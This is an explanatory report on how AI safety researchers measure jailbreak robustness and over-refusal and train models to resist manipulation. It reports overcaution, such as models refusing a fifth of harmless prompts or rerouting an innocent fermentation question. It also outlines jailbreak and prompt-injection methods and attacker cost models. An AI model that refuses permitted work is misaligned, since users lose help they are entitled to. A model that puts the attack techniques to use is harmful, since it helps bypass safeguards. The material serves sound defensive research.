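The 7.7% figure may not hold generally, because Zhu and colleagues studied one company's models and assumed that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Multiple-choice questions also understate the loss, since a model that understood nothing would still guess some answers correctly. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and averaged 40% in a preliminary experiment with an agent. Even so, the loss shrank as models improved, and models have improved further since, so a developer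 can't safely assume that a jailbroken model will be incompetent.

### A model that refuses everything

An attack success rate means little without the rate of false refusals, because a program that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. False refusals are best measured on legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for national security and public safety. Its public set has 500 adversarial prompts, written by experienced red-teamers, on weapons, political violence and crime. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on the same subject, so a request for a plan to repeat a famous crime might be paired with a request for a historical account of it. For every adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous reply would contain.

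Three language models answer these questions about each reply, and the majority decides. The risk score is the average percentage of questions that get a yes, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of attacks worked. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

| Model (2025 results) | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
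| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score of these models. But it refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts, about four times as many as OpenAI's o1, which had only a moderately higher risk score. Using both measures makes it possible to identify a model that avoids risk by refusing everything, since it would score 0 for risk and 100 for over-refusal.

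Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, keeps a live ranking called *Fortress*. In December 2026 it gave GPT-6.2 Astra a risk score of 13.43 (±1.35) and Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 15.60 (±1.92). The margins overlap, so the order of the two could easily be due to chance. The ranking lists over-refusal scores only for older models, so it is impossible to tell whether the newer ones got their low risk scores by refusing too much.

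The ranking also has a flaw in how it treats filters. If a provider's filter blocks an adversarial prompt before the model can reply, the prompt scores zero for risk, which is reasonable. But if the filter blocks a harmless prompt, Scale AI does not count this as a refusal, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on both measures. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test for agents working in biology, avoids this by adding the provider's blocks to the model's own refusals.

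Other recent tests combine the two kinds of error in one number. *CyberDualEval* (2026), which covers computer security, adds the share of safe requests that a model accepts to the share of risky requests that it refuses, and subtracts 1. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or accepts everything scores 0.

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J. *RefusalBench* (2026) used it to rank models on biology prompts, and the result was very different from a ranking by refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the test but had a J close to zero, which means it refused legitimate requests about as often as dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a higher J. But J gives false refusals and dangerous answers equal weight, and a developer worried about biological weapons might accept many false refusals to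 prevent one dangerous answer. Such a developer needs to see the rate of each error separately.

### Older benchmarks and what has replaced them

HarmBench and JailbreakBench gave researchers common sets of harmful requests and common graders, so they could compare attacks and defences. HarmBench has 400 requests and a classifier trained to recognise whether a reply shows the requested behaviour. JailbreakBench has a language model give a yes-or-no verdict on each reply. StrongREJECT measures the quality of the forbidden help a reply gives.

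*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry benchmarking group MLCommons, introduced a different measure called the Resilience Gap. This is the difference between a model's safety score on ordinary harmful requests and its score when testers add jailbreaks. Across 39 text models, the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points with jailbreaks. Using the same grader for both scores makes the comparison fairer. But a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe, because a model that often gives harmful answers without a jailbreak starts with a low score that can't fall much further.

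These benchmarks are outdated for measuring the newest models because their requests have been public for too long and their designers had much weaker chatbots in mind. Researchers still reuse parts of them, as Feng and colleagues did with HarmBench's requests. In 2026, testers of leading models rely more on FORTRESS, on paired tests in biology and computer security, and on agent benchmarks such as AgentDojo. Some have stopped using success rates as the main measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for example, ranks models by what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker.

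FORTRESS is a static test whose public prompts date from early 2025. A developer could train a model on them, which is one reason Scale AI also keeps a private set.

### Should researchers choose simpler targets?

Much of the difficulty in counting successful attacks comes from trying to measure "harm", which is hard to define. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) proposes that academics work more often on narrower problems with clear answers. A researcher could test whether an attack makes a model use a slur, which software can detect without a grader. Or a developer could train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a particular hidden input. Everyone would then know that a successful attack exists and could tell immediately whether someone had found it.

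They also want benchmarks to score different harms separately. HarmBench, for instance, counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so a low score may reflect a design choice instead of a weakness. They favour open-weight models, whose versions stay fixed, over commercial products that change without notice.

Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that progress on a simplified test could create false confidence. Real attackers face a whole system with filters and account monitoring, and they look for weaknesses that such a test leaves out. Defences for image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes sometimes failed when an attacker altered the colours. People also got harmful requests past most leading language models with simple rewordings that automated attacks had missed.

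The result of the password scenario in the ICML benchmark is easy to check, but a researcher who tested only passwords would have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 below Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini was easier to beat overall.

Schwinn and colleagues present their proposal as an addition to realistic testing, and it is persuasive as one. Nikolić and colleagues could measure the jailbreak tax only because they replaced dangerous questions with harmless ones. Simple targets work well for comparing two attack methods or checking whether a defence has any effect, but results on them are much weaker evidence that a product is safe to release.

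## Estimating what an attack costs

Attackers can eventually break almost any current AI system, so a success rate often fails to separate a weak system from a strong one. Suppose someone asks two models to write a defamatory article. The first complies at once, while the second refuses nine versions of the request and complies with the tenth. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) use this example to show that a ten-attempt test records a 100% attack success rate for both models, although the second took ten times the effort to break. Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. For AI systems, the equivalent is the cost to jailbreak, which is the expected money, computation or expert time an attacker needs to find a working jailbreak.

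### The basic formula

The simplest attacker tries one candidate attack after another until one works. If every candidate has the same chance p of working, the attacker needs 1/p candidates on average, so:

*expected cost = cost of trying one candidate ÷ chance that a candidate works*

If a candidate attack costs $2 to try and one in 50 works, the expected cost of a success is $100. A developer who blocks half of the working candidates raises it to $200. The actual cost also depends heavily on luck. At the original odds, about half of attackers would succeed for $70 or less, while one in 20 would still have no working candidate after spending almost $300.

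The estimate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. A jailbreak that gets a single reply is of little use to someone who needs help with a long project, so cost estimates usually concern universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. The first attacker pays to find one, but others can then copy it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

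In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, published estimates in dollars of what it costs to attack four leading models. For the test behind these estimates, described in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Neither set targeted a particular model.

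The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, and the other half state a harmful purpose openly. Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three stages, separately for each model and domain:

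1. They tried each variant on eight requests and kept it if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests and called a variant a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random variants | Found among 500 expert variants | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
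|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 (estimated lower bound) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 (estimated lower bound) |

The two averages follow from the basic formula. The implied cost of testing a random variant against Grok was about $3.65, and 6.3% of the variants worked in at least one domain, which gives $58. For Gemini, a variant cost about $5 to test and 1.8% worked. The red-teamer did far better, with 77% of the expert variants working against Grok and 46% against Gemini. The dollar figures cover only random search. An expert would need to test far fewer variants, but the expert's time also costs money.

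The researchers also asked every question ten times without a jailbreak. Grok answered 15 of the 360 questions at least once, and no other model answered more than one, so repetition alone can't explain the results.

Three automated graders had to agree before a reply counted as a success. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, they wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. The misses matter most in biology, where the graders missed a third of real successes and the researchers found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. They can't have been spread quite so evenly, because the researchers found ten biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 with the same test. Still, the graders may have missed biology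 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini, where the count was zero.

Even so, biology seems to be better defended. When no jailbreak was used, the providers' systems blocked more than 80% of biology requests to Grok and Gemini before the model replied, but none of the requests about explosives. The zeros for Claude and GPT are also unlikely to be due to missed jailbreaks, because human reviewers checked 200 random replies from slightly older versions of these models and found no successful ones.

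### Modelling an attacker who needs only one jailbreak

The $58 average spreads FAR.AI's spending over all 63 jailbreaks, but an attacker can stop at the first. It also treats 63 variations on one idea as if they were 63 separate weaknesses. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore model an attacker who takes candidates in random order, tries each on eight requests and discards it if it works on fewer than half. The attacker tests the survivors on 103 requests in total and stops at the first that passes. A sample of 103 is large enough to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The cost is then:

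*expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before success × redundancy factor*

Suppose an attempt costs 4 cents and 10% of candidates pass the first screen. Every candidate needs eight attempts, and one in ten needs another 95, so the average is 17.5 attempts, or 70 cents. If one candidate in 50 passes both tests, the attacker can expect to spend $35 before the redundancy factor comes in. (The researchers give each candidate a probability of passing, so one with a 50% chance counts as half a success.)

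The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks resemble one another. The researchers measure the overlap between two candidates by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number of different techniques in the pair. They ignore any technique that every candidate uses. Two candidates that share three out of six techniques have an overlap of 0.5. In the simplest case, with n equally successful jailbreaks and the same overlap r between every pair, their formula reduces to:

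*redundancy factor = 1 + (n − 1) × r*

The factor for ten jailbreaks ranges from 1 if they are completely different to 10 if they are identical. An overlap of 0.5 gives a factor of 5.5, which would raise the $35 in the example to about $193.

This correction is open to question, because someone drawing at random from the same pool would hit one of ten near-duplicates just as quickly as one of ten distinct jailbreaks. It makes more sense for an attacker with a different collection of techniques, or for a developer who could block all ten by fixing the idea they share. The modelled cost is therefore more useful as an index of how exposed a model is than as a forecast of what an attacker would spend.

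| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

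The choice of method can change a cost estimate substantially. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch statement, puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24 and describes cyber as Grok's weakest domain. In the modelled estimates, a cyber jailbreak costs $206, and cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains. Near-duplicates may explain the difference. The statement also says a $58 attack works in every domain, but the technical results show no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology, and $58 is the average cost of jailbreaks that work in at least one domain.

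The estimated prices depend more on the researchers' settings than the ranking of models does. An attacker who skipped the first screen would pay $719 to $954 for a Grok jailbreak and $1,900 to $6,200 for a Gemini one, in the domains where any jailbreaks turned up. Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest under every setting the researchers tried.

If no candidate works, the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite cost. The researchers instead apply the 3/n limit for tests with no successes, which amounts to assuming about three successes in the pool. They report a bound of $14,200 for all 12 combinations of model and domain where no candidate worked. The formula should give different bounds for models with different prices, and a higher one for an attacker who skips the screen, but the published figure is the same throughout. The figure is safest treated as the limit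 of what this test could detect. It doesn't show that Claude and GPT are equally hard to break. It also bounds only the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less.

FAR.AI ran these tests in June and July 2026, and OpenAI and Google have released newer models since. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes models from November 2026, but it reports the chance that one attempt succeeds instead of a cost. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts cost the same on both, getting one harmful answer from the OpenAI model would cost about four times as much. This comparison is little help in estimating the cost of a universal jailbreak, which has to work on most requests.

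### What the Minimal Standard requires

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if nobody can readily combine the listed techniques into an attack that reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues built the standard around attacks that several developers already stop with publicly described, usually layered defences, so a model that fails is less secure than existing methods could have made it. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test most closely.

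A pass is much weaker evidence. The standard leaves out many jailbreaks and most kinds of harm. The researchers sent only chat messages, so the results don't cover agents with tools. They also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct, although Anthropic's work suggests that strong models lose little accuracy when jailbroken.

The standard also doesn't count false refusals, so a system that refused everything would meet it. Anthropic's system blocked all 360 of the plain harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 before the model could reply, but the researchers had no harmless requests for comparison. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the leaderboard, FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave recalls asking Fable 5 how sake ferments. The system classified this as a sensitive biology question and switched him to a less capable model.

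### The missing adaptive attacker

The main weakness of the dollar figures is that the test used only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them for so many variants and requests would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress. The test is therefore least informative about the two models that performed best.

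Other evidence suggests that a skilled attacker can break such models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in a matter of weeks.

FAR.AI replies that the leaderboard is "a floor, not a clean bill of health". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that the dollar figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they measure how hard an attack is to find, not what it would sell for. Gleave likewise calls the test a minimum any released model ought to pass.

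The reply is convincing for the models that failed. Someone with the same toolkit and the skill to adapt should be able to break Grok or Gemini without paying more in usage fees than random search costs. But the reply doesn't establish a minimum price for the models that passed, since a skilled attacker might find a jailbreak for less than $14,000. An attacker without the toolkit would also have to build one, and none of the estimates includes that expense.

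FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails with one model will try others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest model within reach. This is true only if the weakest model is capable enough to be useful, and all four models in the test were their developers' flagship products. An attacker who wanted help with explosives from any of them would face Grok's price of $164, however much Anthropic had spent on defending Claude.

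### Measuring the cost in expert hours

AISI measures how long its red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. These experts can adapt their attacks, so the measure covers the kind of attacker that FAR.AI left out. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the red-teamers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would.

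The time experts needed to break some systems had risen sharply. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, calls time a "pretty rough metric". The comparison covers only two systems, and the first would have taken longer to break if nobody had already published a suitable attack. Davies also says AISI's attackers have become more sophisticated as defences have improved. A system that takes them seven hours to break today might have taken much longer with their earlier methods, so hours can understate a defender's progress.

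Protection also varied widely by type of request and by provider. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

### Where the improvement came from

Greater general capability seems to explain little of the fortyfold increase in times. Smarter models might recognise harmful requests more easily, so AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks. The attack data came from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. More capable models tended to resist slightly better, but differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097).

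Davies credits the gains to targeted investment by developers, such as separate classifiers and additional safety training. The weak correlation doesn't prove this on its own, because GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability and the competition tested agents, not requests about biology. The model that took five hours to break in one domain and 10 minutes in another is better evidence, because its general capability was the same in both and so can't explain the gap.

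FAR.AI's results fit the same explanation. Grok and Gemini resisted biology attacks much better than chemistry attacks. Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology and the newer Grok 4.5 had none, but in every other domain Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Gleave says that developers started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and that safeguards take about a year to get ready for use. Chemistry is harder to safeguard because more of the relevant knowledge has ordinary industrial uses.

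If investment is the main cause, developers can't count on their next model to be safer just because it is more capable. AISI points out that a more capable model could even be easier to attack, for instance if it understands a language or code that the smaller model monitoring it does not. But a developer with weak safeguards can improve them without waiting for a better model.

### Counting computation

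Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attacker's effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token:

*operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens*

A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. The researchers add up the operations for the target model, any second model that helps the attacker, and the model that grades the replies. They plot the success rate against this total to find how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half of the harmful requests.

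Researchers tested three older types of attack on ten small open-weight models, with up to ten steps per request. One uses the model's gradients, one has a second language model rewrite the request, and one fills in fixed templates. Against a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the gradient attack needed about 400 trillion operations to reach the halfway point, while the template attack needed only 23 trillion. The template attack also succeeded more often in the end, on 94% of requests compared with 73%. An attacker would have no reason to use the gradient attack, and a developer who tested only against it would overestimate the model's security.

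Extra safety training did not always increase the compute an attack needed. The researchers compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. Template attacks had similar success rates after ten steps, 86% on the original and 83% on the safety-trained model, and the compute needed to reach the halfway point rose from 21 to 25 trillion operations. But the gradient attack succeeded on 67% of requests to the safety-trained model and only 36% of requests to the original. The researchers attribute this to the extra training, which used attacks in ordinary language, whereas the gradient attack produces unusual strings of text. The safety-trained model's protection also varied by subject. Eliciting harassment took about five times as much compute as eliciting cybercrime.

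Part of an attack's measured cost reflects the target model's size rather than its resistance. The gradient attack cost 20 times more on the largest Qwen2.5 model than on the smallest, but the largest has about 15 times as many parameters. Each step of that attack runs the target more than 100 times, so its cost would have risen steeply even if the larger model had been just as easy to fool. The template attack, which runs the target once per step, cost only 2.8 times more.

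The researchers tested no leading commercial models, so the results may not apply to those. They also used no adaptive attacks, which they note would probably lower the costs.

### Choosing between dollars, hours and computation

Dollars are the easiest unit for a customer or a ministry to understand, and a dollar figure can combine different kinds of expense. But FAR.AI calculates the price of an attempt from what the provider charges. If the provider halves its prices, the estimated cost of a jailbreak also halves, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

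Measuring computation avoids this problem and allows a fair comparison between attacks that need one query and attacks that need thousands. It is less practical for commercial models, because outsiders rarely know how many parameters these models have. It also leaves out human skill, which made a large difference in FAR.AI's test.

Counting the hours an attack takes accounts for that skill, but the count depends on who does the work. Few people can do what AISI's experts do, and an expert who tests a system a second time already knows some of its weaknesses. The count can also miss the effect of automation. Once someone has built a tool like Boundary Point Jailbreaking, breaking a system could take very little of an expert's time but still require a lot of computation.

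Converting hours into dollars gives only a rough idea of scale. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, AISI's seven hours would cost $700, and three working weeks would cost $12,000. These sums aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's, because the two organisations used different attackers and different tests of success. A published cost is useful only if it comes with the attacker's skill and starting tools, the requests, and the required success rate. Whether the cost is high enough depends on the threat model, because $14,000 would deter the homework tutor's pupils but would be a small expense for a well-funded group.

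None of the three measures includes the cost of getting caught. Suppose a provider bans an account after 50 suspicious attempts and a replacement costs $20. That adds 40 cents to each attempt. If usage fees are 4 cents per attempt, the total becomes 44 cents, and the expected cost of a jailbreak rises elevenfold. Gleave thinks bans currently add much less than this because resellers offer cheap access to new accounts. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make each lost account more expensive without forcing users to prove who they are.

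## Training models to resist manipulation

Developers can make a model harder to attack by training it to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions from people who have no authority to give them.

### Refusal training

In refusal training, a developer pairs harmful requests with suitable refusals and trains the model to produce those refusals. The developer then usually has the model answer more requests and rewards the answers that human or automated judges prefer. The training also needs to include harmless requests, because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything.

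OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out that a model trained on labelled examples has to work out the rule behind them, which leaves it with a poor sense of where the boundary lies. If every refused request about poisons was in plain English, the model might learn to refuse all help with poisoning, or only to refuse English questions that mention poison. It would behave the same on the training examples either way, and the difference would appear only when someone asked in an encoded form or a rare language. Timm and colleagues note that encoding a request can put it in a form on which the model has had less safety training.

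Refusals can also be shallow. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) describes earlier findings that the first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses. A model that has started to comply tends to continue, so an attacker may only need to influence the opening words.

### Training against the strongest attack

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training itself. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the model's average loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a response is. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the worst case small:

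*min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over t in T of L(f_θ(t(x)), y) ]*

Here x is a request, y is the correct response, and f_θ is the model with parameters θ. T is the set of changes an attacker may make to a request, and L is the loss. For each request, the inner step finds the change that produces the highest loss. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss.

For example, suppose one version of a model fails against 2% of role-play attacks and 30% of coded requests, while another fails against 10% of each. If nine in ten attacks in the training data use role-play and the rest are coded requests, the first version has the lower average failure rate, 4.8% compared with 10%. But an attacker would use coded requests, so the second version is better by the worst-case standard used in adversarial training.

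This method has the best record in image classification. The two defences whose claims Athalye and colleagues could not refute in 2018 both used it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a much larger classifier from 2024, trained on about five billion examples. That classifier correctly labelled 84% of ordinary pictures and 71% of pictures that an attacker had altered within a small fixed limit.

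Zaremba and colleagues point out that finding the worst attack for every example takes a lot of computation, and that the developer has to know T in advance. For language, T includes every way of rewording a request without changing its purpose, and nobody can list them all. Developers therefore train on the attacks they know about.

One response is to train an attacker alongside the defender. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues did this at Microsoft with small open-weight models. The attacker receives a harmful goal and writes a prompt, the defender replies, and a third model scores the reply. The attacker earns a reward if the reply is harmful, and the defender earns one if it is safe. The defender also earns rewards for helpful answers to harmless requests, which discourages it from refusing everything. The attacker and defender take turns training.

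The table compares the resulting model, AdvGRPO, with the original and with two earlier methods that also train an attacker. The first three columns give attack success rates on sets of harmful prompts, one of which, DAN, consists of jailbreaks that people had shared online. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
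|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGRPO's scores on general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, but the share of harmless requests it answered in a second set fell from 99% to 89%. As training went on, the attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, and the defender had little practice with anything else. This lack of variety probably explains its weak result on DAN. All the scores come from static tests.

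### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, act on a model's internal states instead of its choice of words. Training pushes the model's internal states on harmful text away from those of the original model, while keeping its states on harmless text close to the original. If an attack gets the altered model to begin a harmful answer, the model should produce a refusal or nonsense instead of finishing it. Researchers hope that many different jailbreaks lead to similar internal states, so that developers don't have to anticipate each one.

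However, when Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against circuit breakers, it succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests. They attribute this failure to the defense's reliance on attack examples prepared beforehand. In their view, only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

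### Separating instructions from data

StruQ and SecAlign target prompt injection. In StruQ, the application puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separate slots, with reserved markers between them. Software removes any copies of these markers from the data so an attacker can't fake the boundary. The developer trains the model on examples where the data contains a stray instruction and the correct response ignores it.

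SecAlign adds a comparison between two responses to each example, one that follows the real instruction and one that follows the injected instruction. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta SecAlign applies this method to a full-sized open-weight model.

Meta SecAlign did badly in the re-test of 12 defences, and StruQ did no better. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained against StruQ made the model print a chosen phrase in every case they tried. Most of its successes involved text that was disguised as a system-level message. The markers that separate instructions from data are reliable because ordinary software enforces them, but the model has to learn to obey only the instructions, and what it has learned can fail on unfamiliar text.

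### Ranking instructions

A model that ignores every instruction in its data can summarise documents safely, but an assistant has to follow some instructions from users and not others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a model to follow lower-ranked instructions only when they fit with higher-ranked ones. System messages ranked highest, followed by user messages and then text from tools.

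The researchers created two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, a model wrote a request with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish. The researchers placed the parts at different levels and trained the target model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not proceed.

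Wallace and colleagues compared a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had this training with a similar version that didn't. The trained version was more robust on all their main tests, by up to 63%. Robustness also rose by up to 34% against attacks they had deliberately left out of the training: jailbreaks, password theft and injections through tools other than a web browser. General ability was about the same, but the trained model more often refused harmless messages that looked like jailbreaks and innocent questions about its system prompt. The researchers expected powerful attacks to still work.

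OpenAI's more recent version has four levels, with the developer of an application between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it precisely. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and go through the roles from highest to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that role i would accept, then:

*Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁*

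Suppose the system prompt of the school's homework tutor forbids giving final answers. If a pupil asks for hints in French, the tutor gives them in French, because that doesn't break the rule, but it ignores a request for the final answer.

The researchers train the model on simple rules that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacker model has a limited number of tries to write a lower-ranked message that makes the current model break the rule. The researchers then train the model on that message, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. Some tasks are harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model fails these if it refuses.

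When the researchers applied this method to GPT-5 Mini, its average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also paid 127 people to attack the model, with bounties for success, and let them refine their attacks. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 compared with 33).

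Scores in science and mathematics stayed about the same. However, when ordinary chat replies were compared with those of OpenAI's older o1 model, GPT-5 Mini's win rate fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of whether users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Without the harmless tasks, the model's helpfulness score on sensitive requests was 61% instead of 77%.

Other researchers have since varied the training data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and accounts for how serious a violation is. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) gives a model two conflicting text-processing tasks and uses ordinary programs to produce the right and wrong responses, so nobody has to write or grade them.

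### Teaching a model its rules

Deliberative alignment tackles the problem that a model has to guess the rules from examples. It applies to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI developed the method for its o-series models and trains them in four stages:

1. It trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model a range of requests along with the relevant safety rules, and records the reasoning and the answers. It then deletes the rules from the records.
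3. It trains the model on the best records, so that the model learns to recall the rules and reason about them unprompted.
4. It has the model answer more requests and rewards good answers, using a second model that can read the rules as the judge.

OpenAI reported that o1 balanced resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other three were not reasoning models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning the rules and how much from reasoning.

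Later tests on open-weight models are less favourable. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on safety reasoning written by other, mostly larger models. The small models learned the style of reasoning but still gave some harmful answers, and their internal states during those answers resembled those of the models before this training. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, many requests that had first produced a harmful answer produced a safe one more than half the time.

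Pathmanathan and Huang therefore had the system pick whichever of the eight answers least resembled the untrained model's output. This cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but lowered scores by 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its general ability after learning from a poor teacher with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's method may avoid some of these losses because the model learns from its own reasoning.

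Ri and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning of four open-weight models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, has any effect on whether they refuse. A simple classifier could predict whether a model would eventually refuse from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning, with 76% to 88% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. About three-quarters of the passages that looked like a change of mind came when the outcome was already practically certain.

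An early decision is reasonable if the request is obviously harmful or harmless. But turning on reasoning did not make these models better overall at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Three complied more often with both kinds of request, and the fourth refused both more often.

### What more reasoning time buys

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI asked in January 2025 whether a model resists attacks better if it reasons for longer. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, which had no extra training against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic or answering a question from a web page containing injected instructions, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning time increased. Unlike most defences, longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, but each answer takes more computation.

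Human attackers also found o1-preview harder to exploit when it reasoned more. Forty red-teamers attacked the model at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all took around 16 attempts, so the benefit didn't rise steadily.

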